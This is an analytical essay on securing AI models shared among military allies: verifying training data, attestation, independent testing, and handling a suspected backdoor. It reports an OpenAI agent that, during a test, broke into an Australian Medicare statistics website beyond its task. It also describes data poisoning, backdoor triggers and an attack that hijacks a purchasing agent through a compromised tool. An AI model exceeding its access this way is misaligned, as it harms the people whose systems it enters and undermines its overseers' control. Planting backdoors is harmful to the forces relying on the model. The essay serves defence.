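A dishonest builder could commit to 20,000 clean images and then train version 13 on those plus 250 others. Researchers have looked for ways to rule this out.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the builder saves the weights at regular intervals and fixes in advance the random numbers that training will use. A verifier repeats some stretches of the training and checks that each produces nearly the same weights as the builder saved. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so the verifier also checks for this improvement. If the detector shows none on the images that the builder says it used, the record is probably false. In the experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research.

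Repeating random stretches of training is much less likely to catch a small number of extra images. If training consists of 1,000 stretches and the builder slipped the 250 images into five of them, a verifier who repeats 20 has only about a 10% chance of picking an affected one. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to repeat about 450 stretches, nearly half of the training. The verifier also needs the training images, which the builder wanted to keep secret.

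A zero-knowledge proof avoids the second problem because it lets the verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing the data that went into it. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that uses such proofs to show that a model was trained on a committed dataset. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights and 16 images per step. At that rate, ten passes through 20,000 images would take 12,500 steps, or about 130 days, which is too slow for an update that the recipient needs this week. If a saboteur had tampered with the images before they were committed, the proof would still be correct and the detector would still have a backdoor.

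### Attestation and confidential computing

The builder could instead use a computer chip to produce evidence about the training. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, often called an enclave, which the chip encrypts so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. This is called confidential computing. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This produces an attestation, which is evidence that this particular program is running in the enclave.

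For version 13, the two partners would first agree on a training program. The builder would run it in an enclave on its own images. At the end, the program would issue a signed statement containing hashes of the program, the image set and the finished detector. The recipient would then have evidence that the agreed program turned those images into this detector, without seeing any of the images. Cloud companies already sell this technology, called confidential computing, and Nvidia has built it into its main AI chips since the H100 generation. It takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and the NSA and its partners recommend secure enclaves for processing data.

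The recipient has to trust the hardware, which has failed before. Anyone who extracts an attestation key from a processor can forge a statement that an approved program is running in an enclave. In 2018 researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted these keys from Intel processors using only software, and Intel issued fixes. In October 2025 another team published TEE.fail, which extracted keys from up-to-date Intel machines using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. The manufacturers do not promise protection against people who can physically tamper with the machine.

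This exception matters more in a coalition than in a commercial cloud. A cloud customer mainly fears hackers and curious staff, and guards can keep most of them away from the servers. In a coalition, the suspect may be the builder, whose soldiers guard the server room. The partners could put the machine in a jointly guarded building or in a third partner's data centre. They would still depend on a few chip makers, most of them American, which may worry a government that remembers Crypto AG.

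### What allied security agencies ask for

The joint guidance of May 2025 recommends that organisations verify data before taking it in, sign the dataset on arrival and check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the whole database. It also urges buyers to demand formal certificates that datasets and models are free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier that never looked for tampering could honestly sign one.

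Some of the advice is outdated. The agencies suggest adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues are evidence against this. The agencies also write that slow changes in a model's performance suggest natural drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack, but a backdoor causes neither until someone uses the trigger.

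The Australian Signals Directorate revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026, joined by agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations should require component lists, quarantine outside data until they have tested it, and keep a register of approved model versions, testing each new version before adding it. Their contracts should give them the right to audit suppliers. The recipient of version 13 could do all of this without asking the builder for any images. The guidance also states that adversaries are already poisoning training data. It cites the 2025 document as confirmation, but that document describes methods and their costs without naming a victim.

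AI agents add a further problem because a partner may have to accept the actions of an ally's agents as well as the outputs of its models. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends that every agent have its own cryptographic identity and be listed in a register, and that systems refuse any unlisted agent. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions. High-stakes actions should require approval from a human as well as several agents.

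In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad powers over purchasing. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent itself carried out each action. In the same way, a signed message from an ally's agent shows which agent sent it, but not whether somebody manipulated the agent first.

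The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of what a headquarters might want an agent to do with targets or intelligence. Yet agents already support critical tasks in the defence sector, according to the opening of the May guidance. Allies that ignore the advice should at least tell their partners where they have done so.

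### Tests that the builder does not control

None of these records shows whether version 13 finds launchers in the recipient's valley. Someone other than the builder has to test that.

Allies already have legal arrangements for testing equipment on one another's ranges. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists American agreements with eleven countries and a five-country programme with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A state can pay for each use of an ally's test site or test jointly with the ally, and it can send its own staff to work there. Stanley-Lockman expects this to be quicker than building joint test ranges for AI, which might be better technically but would require governments to agree on budgets and coordinate their plans. Testing at an unfamiliar site can also reveal whether a detector relies on features of its builder's own range.

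States could save more time by accepting one another's test results. Under the Common Criteria, about thirty states already recognise security certificates for ordinary IT products, though mostly for the lower levels of scrutiny. Above those levels, they often insist on their own tests. No similar arrangement for military AI models seems to be public. Such an arrangement would have to account for frequent model updates, because a certificate for version 12 provides little evidence about version 13. Each certificate should therefore include the hash of the exact file tested, and a drone should load only that file.

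Tests are most informative when the builder has not seen the test images. NIST has long tested companies' face-recognition software on photographs that the companies cannot inspect. The recipient of version 13 could likewise test the detector on 400 of its own photographs of launchers. If the builder claims that the detector finds 95% of them and it finds only 88%, chance is not a plausible explanation, because random variation would rarely shift the result by more than about two percentage points. The cause may still be innocent. For example, the photographs may show a forest that the builder's drones never flew over. The recipient can send the builder a hash of the test set in advance, to show that it did not choose difficult photographs after seeing the results.

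If the builder will not release the weights and the recipient will not release its photographs, both can load their files into an enclave that reveals only the score. The recipient should not reuse the same photographs too often, because a builder that sees enough scores can adjust its detector to those photographs.

A high score on hidden images does not rule out a backdoor. A red team, which tries to make the system fail, can look for more unusual faults. Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) that red teams should be able to block deployment. He writes that American programme managers can currently acknowledge a team's findings and field the system anyway by declaring the risk acceptable. He wants the teams to include liaison officers from allied forces and to test models on the vehicles those forces use. His example is a Soviet-designed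 T-72 tank operated by a coalition partner, which a model may have learned to classify as hostile.

Ruzic begins with a case from March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Iraq and killed both crew members. Nobody sabotaged the battery, and it contained no modern AI, but the case shows what partners risk when they rely on each other's automated identification. His article is an opinion piece without experiments, but its main proposal seems right, because a manager who is behind schedule has strong reasons to accept a risk that mostly falls on an ally's soldiers.

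The power to block updates needs limits, because a compromised partner could use it to keep a badly needed update off everyone's drones, which would also be sabotage. A sensible rule might let each partner's team block an update for its own forces, but require a joint team to share repeatable test results with the other partners if it wants to block the update for everyone.

### When two national models contradict each other

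Documentation could help to resolve a situation that Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs intelligence policy at NATO, described at a conference in Denver in May 2026. Two allies each train a model on their own imagery, using their own labelling rules and priorities, and then send a NATO commander reports that contradict each other. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and with how much confidence, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

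Suppose one country's model labels a vehicle "launcher" with 90% confidence and another's labels it "truck" with 80% confidence. Without further information, the commander will probably believe the report with the higher number. But tests on a common set of images might have shown that the first model was right in only 70 of 100 cases when its confidence was 90%, and the second in 85 of 100 cases when its confidence was 80%. The second report would then deserve more weight. Or the documentation might show that the second country labels every truck-mounted launcher "truck", in which case the reports do not conflict.

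Lynch was talking about interoperability, not sabotage, but a poisoned model would first show up in the same way, as one report that disagrees with another. If allies have not recorded their labelling rules, training data and test results, they cannot easily tell tampering from a difference in vocabulary. With good records, the commander can also see when agreement between reports means little, for instance because both countries built on the same base model.

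Lynch wants NATO to agree on common model documentation, data descriptions and rules for confidence levels. He thinks the next three years will decide whether it does so before the technology outpaces its rules. Agreement will not be easy because the 32 members have their own classification systems, and some already use AI on satellite images while others are still debating whether to. He said that even commercial imagery mostly enters NATO's intelligence systems "through exceptions and workarounds".

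The table sets out what each safeguard would give the recipient of version 13 and how far its use had come by October 2026.

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open | What the builder must disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file is the one the key holder approved | Tampering before signing; a stolen key | Nothing beyond the file | In use |
| Component list | What the author says the system contains | Omissions and false entries | Suppliers, models and datasets, at least by name | In use for software; new and voluntary for AI |
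| Signed provenance record | Who recorded each change, and when | Whether the change was honest | Handling history, perhaps to an auditor only | Recommended by allied agencies; extent of use unclear |
| NATO label with a strong binding | This label belongs to this file | Whether the content is true | The label | In use for access control |
| Commitment to images | The image set has not changed since the commitment | Whether the model was trained on that set | One hash, plus any images opened later | In use for website certificates; no known military use for training data |
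| Attestation | An approved program ran on certain hardware | Physical attacks; faults in the program; bad data | The program, but not the images | In use in commercial clouds; no known use for coalition training |
| Repeating parts of the training | The recorded data and steps lead to these weights | Small additions in stretches nobody repeats | Training data and saved weights, to the verifier | Only researched |
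| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The model came from the committed data | Tampering in those data | Almost nothing | Only researched, on small models |
| Hidden test images | Accuracy on the recipient's own scenes | Backdoors | The model, or access to it in an enclave | In use for face recognition |
| Tests on an ally's range | Performance away from the builder's own site | Later versions; conditions not tested | The system, to the host of the range | In use for conventional equipment; proposed for AI |
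| Red team with power to block | The system survived the attacks that the team tried | Attacks that nobody thought of | Extensive access, to the team | In use for network security, according to Ruzic; proposed for AI |

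## What should partners do when they suspect sabotage?

Suppose a scan flags version 13 of the vehicle detector, which one peacekeeping partner built and the other two already use. Someone may have planted a backdoor, the detector may have learned an innocent shortcut, or the builder may have trained it in an unusual way. Kunertova warns that the opacity of AI leaves more room for misperception and miscalculation. The scan is also less able to distinguish between these explanations than its error rates suggest.

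Imagine 10,000 models that have each given somebody a reason to run the scan, and assume that saboteurs have tampered with 1% of them, or 100. The scan catches 90% of these, which makes 90 correct alarms. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 clean models, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, so an alarm means sabotage about 15% of the time:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

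The 1% is an assumption, because nobody knows how common such sabotage is. If the rate were 10%, two-thirds of alarms would be correct, but at 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 sabotaged models that the first test flagged, but only about 25 of the 495 clean ones. About 77% of the models flagged by both tests would then be sabotaged. But if both tests react to the same innocent shortcut, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

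A partner that accused the builder after every alarm would be wrong at least five times out of six. It would probably be wrong more often, because even a real backdoor may have been planted by an intruder, a labelling contractor or the firm that made the base model.

Partners need much less certainty to take the detector out of use than to blame anyone for sabotage. At a 15% chance of sabotage, a pause is worthwhile if a sabotaged detector would do more than about 6.5 times as much harm as the pause. A detector that helps to select targets will often meet that condition, while one that counts trucks for a traffic survey may not.

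### The first hours and days

The order of the steps matters because some of them can destroy evidence that investigators will need later.

1. Preserve the logs. The partner copies the detector's file, the code around it, the images that led to the alarm and the records of who changed what. It stores the copies where the system's administrators cannot edit them.
2. Isolate the component. The partner disconnects the detector from the shared map, blocks automatic updates and keeps its detections out of the next training set. A copy can go on running on a separate machine, where investigators can try suspected triggers on it.
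3. Return to a known good version, meaning one that the partners have a specific reason to consider clean.
4. Warn the other users. The first message needs only the hash of the suspect file, what happened and what the sender has done about it. It should not name a culprit.
5. Switch to a rehearsed fallback if no trustworthy version is ready.
6. Investigate jointly.

The partner that suspects sabotage should warn the others as soon as the detector is offline, since they may be relying on it.

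A fallback can easily fail for lack of people. If the drones send 10,000 images a day and an analyst can check 500, replacing the detector takes 20 analysts. A headquarters with four analysts can check only a fifth of the images, so it has to decide beforehand which roads and villages come first. It also has to switch the detector off occasionally on an ordinary working day to check whether the analysts can still do the job. A second detector would be faster than analysts, but it should not share a base model with the first.

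The joint investigation should include the builder, even if it is the main suspect, because it has the training images and the people who know them. A third partner can keep the preserved copies. If the builder committed to its image set with a hash, investigators can check particular images against the hash.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that the officials taking part wanted to agree on escalation thresholds and set up communication channels before an AI crisis. They also discussed whether to share threat intelligence only within small trusted groups or broadly, even with potential adversaries.

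### Why an earlier version may be no better

Suppose a saboteur slipped 250 tampered images into the training pool in March. The partners trained version 9 on that pool in April, and they notice the problem in version 13 in October. Versions 9 to 12 probably contain the same backdoor, so going back to version 12 is unlikely to help. Checking hashes and signatures won't reveal the backdoor, because nobody altered the files after training. Version 8 is clean, but it was not trained on the new launcher that version 13 was meant to recognise. If the partners keep only the last three versions, they no longer have version 8.

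To pick the right version, the partners have to find out when the tampering happened. Provenance records would show when each batch of images arrived. If the investigators know the trigger, they can also try it on the old versions. If version 8 finds launchers with a yellow square and version 9 misses them, the images added in between were probably the source. Without a known trigger, ordinary tests of the old versions will not help, since version 13 passed those too. If the backdoor came with the base model, every version may contain it.

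Automatic systems can also undo a successful return to an earlier version. OpenAI describes an outage, unrelated to sabotage, in which engineers restored service by removing a faulty configuration. They tried to block it from being deployed again, but a separate bug kept the block from working properly. An automated deployment then put the configuration back, and the service failed again. An update server could similarly reinstall version 13 on the drones overnight.

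Training data need restoring as well as the model, because analysts may have been accepting version 13's labels for months.

### Why a partner might keep quiet

A partner that discloses sabotage suffers most of the resulting harm, while its allies get most of the benefit. If it traces the tampered images to its own contractor, a warning reveals its weak security and embarrasses the minister who vouched for the detector. Its allies may then refuse its images. A partner that learned of the sabotage from a spy in the enemy's intelligence service has a more defensible reason to stay silent, because a detailed warning could expose the spy.

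A warning can also reach the wrong people. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) recalls that the United States hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because officials feared that communist sympathisers there would pass it on. If the saboteur works for one of the partners warned, the warning gives him time to destroy evidence. Lin-Greenberg also notes that states often share only finished reports, which generally omit technical data. Allies who receive such a report about a backdoor may not get the sample images they need to check it.

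A very short first warning, such as "Stop using the file with this hash", avoids some of these problems because it doesn't reveal how the sender found out or whose contractor was at fault. The partners could also agree that no partner will lose access for promptly reporting its own failure, although a government may doubt that its allies would keep that promise after soldiers had died.

### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

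In 2026 OpenAI, an American supplier, took months to tell the allied government of Australia about an intrusion by one of its AI agents. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when it broke into a statistics website that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the state health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

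| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the e-mail, almost 36 hours later |
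| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

This was not sabotage, but it shows how long a warning can take even when the sender has no hostile purpose. OpenAI sent its warning 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. OpenAI says that the agent took actions the company did not intend, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records or deleted data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names.

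At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned it was better to inform those affected even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

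A coalition partner that suspects a shared detector has been sabotaged could easily delay warning the others, with the excuse that it wants to be sure first. Since a single alarm is usually false, making sure could take weeks, and the other partners would keep using the detector in the meantime.

There were also delays inside the Australian government, where officials initially rated the incident as low in impact. A week after noticing the e-mail, a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. There may have been good security reasons for this, but it means the recipient of the warning also wanted control over its disclosure.

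Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. A coalition can easily solve the mailbox problem by giving every partner and supplier the name of an officer who is on duty at all hours. Setting deadlines is harder. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Australia is considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Without waiting for such a law, coalition partners could write contracts that require suppliers to report a credible suspicion within, say, 24 hours and allow them to explain it later.

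### Attribution and escalation

If the investigators confirm that someone sabotaged the detector, the partners still have to decide whom to hold responsible. The wrong answer could damage the coalition or start a confrontation with an outside state. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) studies this danger. The British foreign ministry commissioned the work from RAND Europe, a research organisation, which analysed how five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure might affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

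RAND's project summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, reports that British defence becomes less credible to adversaries and allies if they merely perceive its AI as vulnerable. Attacks on military AI may also shift the offence-defence balance towards offence. The study finds that miscalculation and mistrust can arise because it is hard to tell an attack from a malfunction and to establish who carried it out. Cheap tools make attribution even harder because they add non-state groups to the possible attackers.

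The most serious finding on escalation concerns command and communication systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose an attacker corrupts software that sorts a country's conventional radar data, and the same network carries warnings of nuclear attack. The attacker may only want to hide some aircraft, but the victim could reasonably fear that somebody is preparing a nuclear first strike.

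Scenarios can show how such a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is. Kunertova puts less emphasis on the role of AI and expects escalation to depend on effects on the ground, such as damage and casualties, whether or not the system uses AI. The two views are compatible, since a government might misjudge the cause of a failure because AI is opaque and still base the strength of its response on how many people died.

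RAND recommends that governments bring these attacks into international talks on AI, share information about threats, incidents and attribution with allies, and review serious incidents. It also advises them to spread expertise beyond technical teams, make systems more robust with recovery plans and fallbacks, and agree on red lines and communication channels with adversaries. The finding on credibility makes the advice on sharing harder to follow, because a defence ministry has one more reason to hide an incident from allies if looking vulnerable weakens its country's standing even with them. Confidential sharing would at least keep the news from adversaries.

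### Can suspicion alone serve an adversary?

Lin-Greenberg argues more broadly that AI puts particular strain on alliances because several governments with different interests have to agree before they act. AI speeds up military operations, which leaves them less time to agree. Governments may also trust AI to different degrees. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 43% of respondents in Turkey and 40% in Poland trusted AI, but only 25% in the United States and 21% in Canada. An adversary can also use AI to set allies against one another, for instance with a fake video that shows a leader questioning the alliance. He expects these problems to be worse in temporary coalitions, which have fewer shared institutions.

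His article develops a theory but does not test it. The survey covers the public, whose views may differ from those of commanders, and his examples of sowing mistrust are fake recordings, not poisoned models. But a suspected backdoor would probably cause the same trouble. For example, if one partner switched the detector off and another kept it running, they could have different maps of the same area within hours.

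NATO has dealt with shrinking decision times before. Lin-Greenberg writes that until 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left NATO a week to decide on a response. When the estimate fell to 14 days, NATO had only four days to decide, so it gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own. He suggests delegating authority similarly for AI-enabled warfare, but admits that this gives adversaries more chances to deceive a junior commander. When partners suspect sabotage, they should delegate the power to pause a system, since a mistaken pause is easier to reverse than a mistaken strike.

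An enemy can also exploit the partners' power to pause a system. On the eve of an operation, an enemy that has never tampered with the detector could announce that it poisoned version 13. If the partners then switch the detector off, the false claim alone will have disabled it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), a study of AI in nuclear command and control, warns of a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison data, which could lead to paralysis or unintended escalation. Its evidence comes from interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise.

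The partners should give little weight to an enemy's claim that it has sabotaged the system if the enemy would say so whether or not it was true. The claim might even be slightly reassuring, because an enemy with a working backdoor has good reason to keep it secret until it can be used. A trigger that works when the partners try it is much stronger evidence of a flaw, but it does not prove sabotage. An enemy with a leaked copy of the detector could search it for a shortcut that it learned by accident in training, publish the pattern and claim that one of the allies planted it.

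Suspicion alone can therefore help an adversary, mainly if the partners have no agreed rule for handling it. Before they pause a system they urgently need, they might require that two different kinds of test raise an alarm, or that every partner can reproduce the trigger. If the evidence is weaker, they could keep the detector running and have analysts check a larger sample of its results, including images in which it found nothing. Dismissing every warning as a bluff would help a real saboteur.

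### Would Article 5 apply?

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* reports that NATO considers that cyberattacks on allies may amount to an armed attack, allowing it to invoke Article 5. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the NATO official responsible for cyber and digital policy, said much the same in December 2026. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* (2026) reports that a large-scale cyberattack could be grounds for invoking the article under certain circumstances.

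Neither statement gives a threshold or mentions a poisoned model. If a foreign state corrupted a detector and many soldiers died as a result, the allies could probably treat it as an armed attack, provided they could agree on who did it. Tampering that the partners discovered in time would be a much weaker case. Article 5 also offers little help if the saboteur is an allied government. Article 3, which obliges allies to defend themselves, is more relevant to most incidents. The Atlantic Council notes that NATO helps members build their cyber defences but does not provide them, so a partner with a suspicious detector should expect to do most of the early work itself.

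### Do allied exercises rehearse corrupted AI?

NATO's largest cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, does not appear to rehearse responses to AI sabotage. Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told The Irish Times, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise" (*‘There is real pressure’*, 2026). The newspaper reports that some 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner states took part in the 2026 edition, which ended in Tallinn, Estonia, on 4 December. Most took part remotely, and other reports give totals from 1,300 to more than 2,000. Participants defended digital versions of their own countries against ransomware, data theft and attacks on satellite communications.

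The scenario closest to a sabotaged detector involved an anti-drone system. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) reports that malware that NATO's information technology agency wrote for the exercise had compromised the system. The scenario is useful practice in isolating a military system and warning others, although malware is easier to remove than a backdoor.

Other exercises use AI as a tool. At Locked Shields 2026, which involved more than 4,000 experts from 41 countries, attackers used AI to find weaknesses and defenders used it to spot anomalies, according to Arvutimaailm's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026). The targets included air defence and battle management systems. Yeni Şafak reports that participants in the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise built and evaluated their own AI agents for cyber operations. In the command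 exercise Steadfast Duel 2026, headquarters used NATO's Maven system to exchange information and build a common picture of the battlefield, according to Libertad Digital's *La OTAN pone a prueba sus planes de defensa* (2026). No public account of these exercises mentions a poisoned model or a deliberately corrupted Maven, though classified parts could have included either.

NATO seems to recognise that its members should prepare for such incidents. At its cyber defence conference in November 2026, Ellermann-Kingombe called for realistic exercises in information-sharing and continuity, and spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026). At an earlier Cyber Coalition exercise, an American military lawyer said that lawyers were examining whether states could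 make the necessary agreements in advance instead of improvising them during an attack, the Czech site natoaktual.cz reports.

An exercise like Steadfast Duel would be a good place to start, because its participants already depend on a shared AI system. The organisers could alter a copy of the vehicle detector so that it misses launchers in one valley, without telling anyone. The cause should be sabotage in half of the runs and an honest mistake, such as an error in converting labels, in the rest. The organisers could then measure how long the headquarters takes to notice the problem, how long it takes to warn the other partners, and how often it accuses the wrong partner.

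## Is one shared system safer than several national ones?

The three peacekeeping partners could stop sharing a vehicle detector and each run their own. A saboteur who corrupted one detector would then leave the other two working. But each partner would have to pay for, guard and test its own detector, which the smallest might struggle to do. NATO's members argued publicly about this choice in 2026, mostly over Palantir's Maven platform.

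### The case for each arrangement

A common platform is quick to set up. NATO bought Maven within six months of outlining what it wanted, while France does not expect to start deploying its alternative, Arcadia, until the end of 2027. Users of a common platform see the same map and can use the same names for vehicles, so armies have fewer labels to translate. Sharing also concentrates scarce expertise. If the allies have 64 people who can examine a model for tampering, all 64 can work on one platform, whereas 32 national systems would get two each. One repair then protects everyone, including small states that could not build such a platform themselves.

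With a national system, each government decides who sees its data, which updates to install and when to switch the system off, without asking a supplier or 31 allies. An enemy has to attack several systems instead of one, and a paint scheme that fools one detector may not fool another. Separate systems can also serve as checks on each other.

In a federated arrangement, each state keeps its own data and software but follows common standards for exchanging results. Unlike federated learning, this does not require a jointly trained model. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, makes this case for Arcadia in Mediafax's *Exerciții NATO*. He argues that if command posts have their own servers and connect to one another instead of to a distant central cloud, the rest can keep working when the enemy destroys some of them. A state could also replace its software without making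 its allies replace theirs. If the standards work well, the partners get most of the benefits of a common map and keep control of their own systems.

### Why Germany and France kept Maven out of their own forces

Germany objected mainly to who operates the software. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, the head of the German armed forces' cyber branch, ruled out Palantir for the military cloud that Germany is building. He said that Palantir's own representatives operate Maven at NATO, and that giving industry employees access to Germany's national data was currently unthinkable. But dpa-AFX's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software* reports that he was interested in what the software can do and said that Germany uses it at NATO.

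Palantir replied that customers can install and use its software without company staff on site, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundeswehr will Palantir vorläufig nicht einsetzen*. Both statements could be true, since Palantir was describing what the software allows and Daum was describing how NATO uses it. Germany chose two German suppliers and a French one for testing. By September it was reviewing offers from 30 companies and planned to introduce an alternative to Palantir in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026).

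France objected to depending on a foreign supplier and questioned how well Maven works with other systems. In June, Justel asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" and said the system had not integrated the requirements of NATO's Federated Mission Networking framework. Palantir answered that Maven complies with the framework's principles and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. A spokesman for NATO's command called the system compatible. Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026) reports all three statements. They conflict less than they seem to, because a system can follow a standard's principles before it has passed every test.

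Arcadia's first deployment will offer basic services such as messaging and file sharing, with logistics and targeting to follow, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense*, so it will not match Maven soon. It might also become a shared system. Minval Politika's *Франция создает собственный военный ИИ в качестве альтернативы Maven*, citing the French newspaper Les Echos, lists Belgium, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Germany and Sweden as interested. If all six adopted it, they would depend on French suppliers much as Maven's users depend on Palantir.

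### Who slowed down Ukraine's drones?

In October 2026, Ukraine's Starshield terminals began to lose their connection whenever they moved faster than 160 km/h, according to Associated Press' *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026). Starshield is the military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Ukraine uses it to steer interceptor drones that chase Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at more than 400 km/h. The limit came without warning, and in Kyiv Independent's *No one's owning up to throttling Ukraine's military Starlink*, a Ukrainian sergeant estimated the losses at tens of millions of dollars.

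A letter to Musk from senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) dates the first restrictions to 13–24 October. Ukraine then confirmed that the old speeds were back (KJZZ, *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink*, 2026). On 12 November, Ukraine reported the same limit again along the entire front line (Bellini, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*). By early December the problem was still not fully solved (Voice of America, *Рубіо*). A summary with some details from Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* shows that the explanations contradicted one another.

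| Date in 2026 | Who | Explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Musk | The US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits to Starshield | KJZZ |
| By 15 October | Unnamed US officials | A technical malfunction | Kyiv Independent |
| 16 October | President Trump | It was not him, and he did not think it was Musk | Associated Press |
| 16 October | Two US officials and a Western one | The order came from inside the White House | Reuters |
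| 20–21 October | The US defence secretary and secretary of state | SpaceX can impose limits or decide on access itself | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| 21 October | Sources of the Wall Street Journal | Musk gave the order personally | Reuters |
| 24 October | Musk | Ukraine broke Starlink's terms by using it for attacks; the government controls Starshield | KJZZ |
| 12 November | A SpaceX official | Nothing has changed | Bellini |
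| 2 December | The US secretary of state | The Starshield contracts are not yet in force | Voice of America |

On 25 November, European Pravda's *Замкнене коло* (2026) quoted Ukraine's acting envoy in Washington as saying that none of the main parties had been able to find out who had decided on the restrictions. A NATO official said on 1 December that the alliance could not tell either. So seven weeks after the restrictions began, neither the user nor NATO knew whom to ask to lift them.

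If somebody secretly imposed the speed limit and then denied it, that was sabotage by the definition used here. An accidental fault or open enforcement of published terms would not be. A sharp cut-off at one speed looks more like a setting than a random breakdown, and Ukraine says its military investigation reached the same conclusion about the November limits. But a setting can also be changed by mistake, and Ukraine is a party to the dispute.

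Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* describes a possible earlier case. Three people familiar with the order said Musk had Starlink coverage cut in areas including Kherson while Ukraine was trying to retake them. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Starshield is only a rough guide to what could happen to Maven. A satellite terminal works only while connected to the operator's network, whereas NATO says it runs Maven on its own servers. Ukraine is also not a NATO member, and its relations with Washington were poor at the time.

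### Can anyone switch off Maven?

In October, when European governments were worried about the Starshield restrictions, Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the United Kingdom and Europe, said that neither the company nor the American government could remotely enter a customer's system and shut it down. He added that customers decide whether Palantir employees help to run Maven, and that any who did would need a security clearance and citizenship of the customer's country, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. These assurances partly answer Daum's objection.

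The assurance comes from the supplier. Exame (2026) points out that it is not an independent technical finding, and that the installation options Palantir advertises may not match what NATO bought. NATO's accreditation is more independent, but NATO's public announcement of it does not confirm Mosley's claim.

NATO could check part of the claim by running a copy of the platform for three months without any outside connection, which would show what keeps working without Palantir. Setting the copy's clock forward by a year might also reveal a hidden expiry date. Neither test would rule out a shutdown command in a later update.

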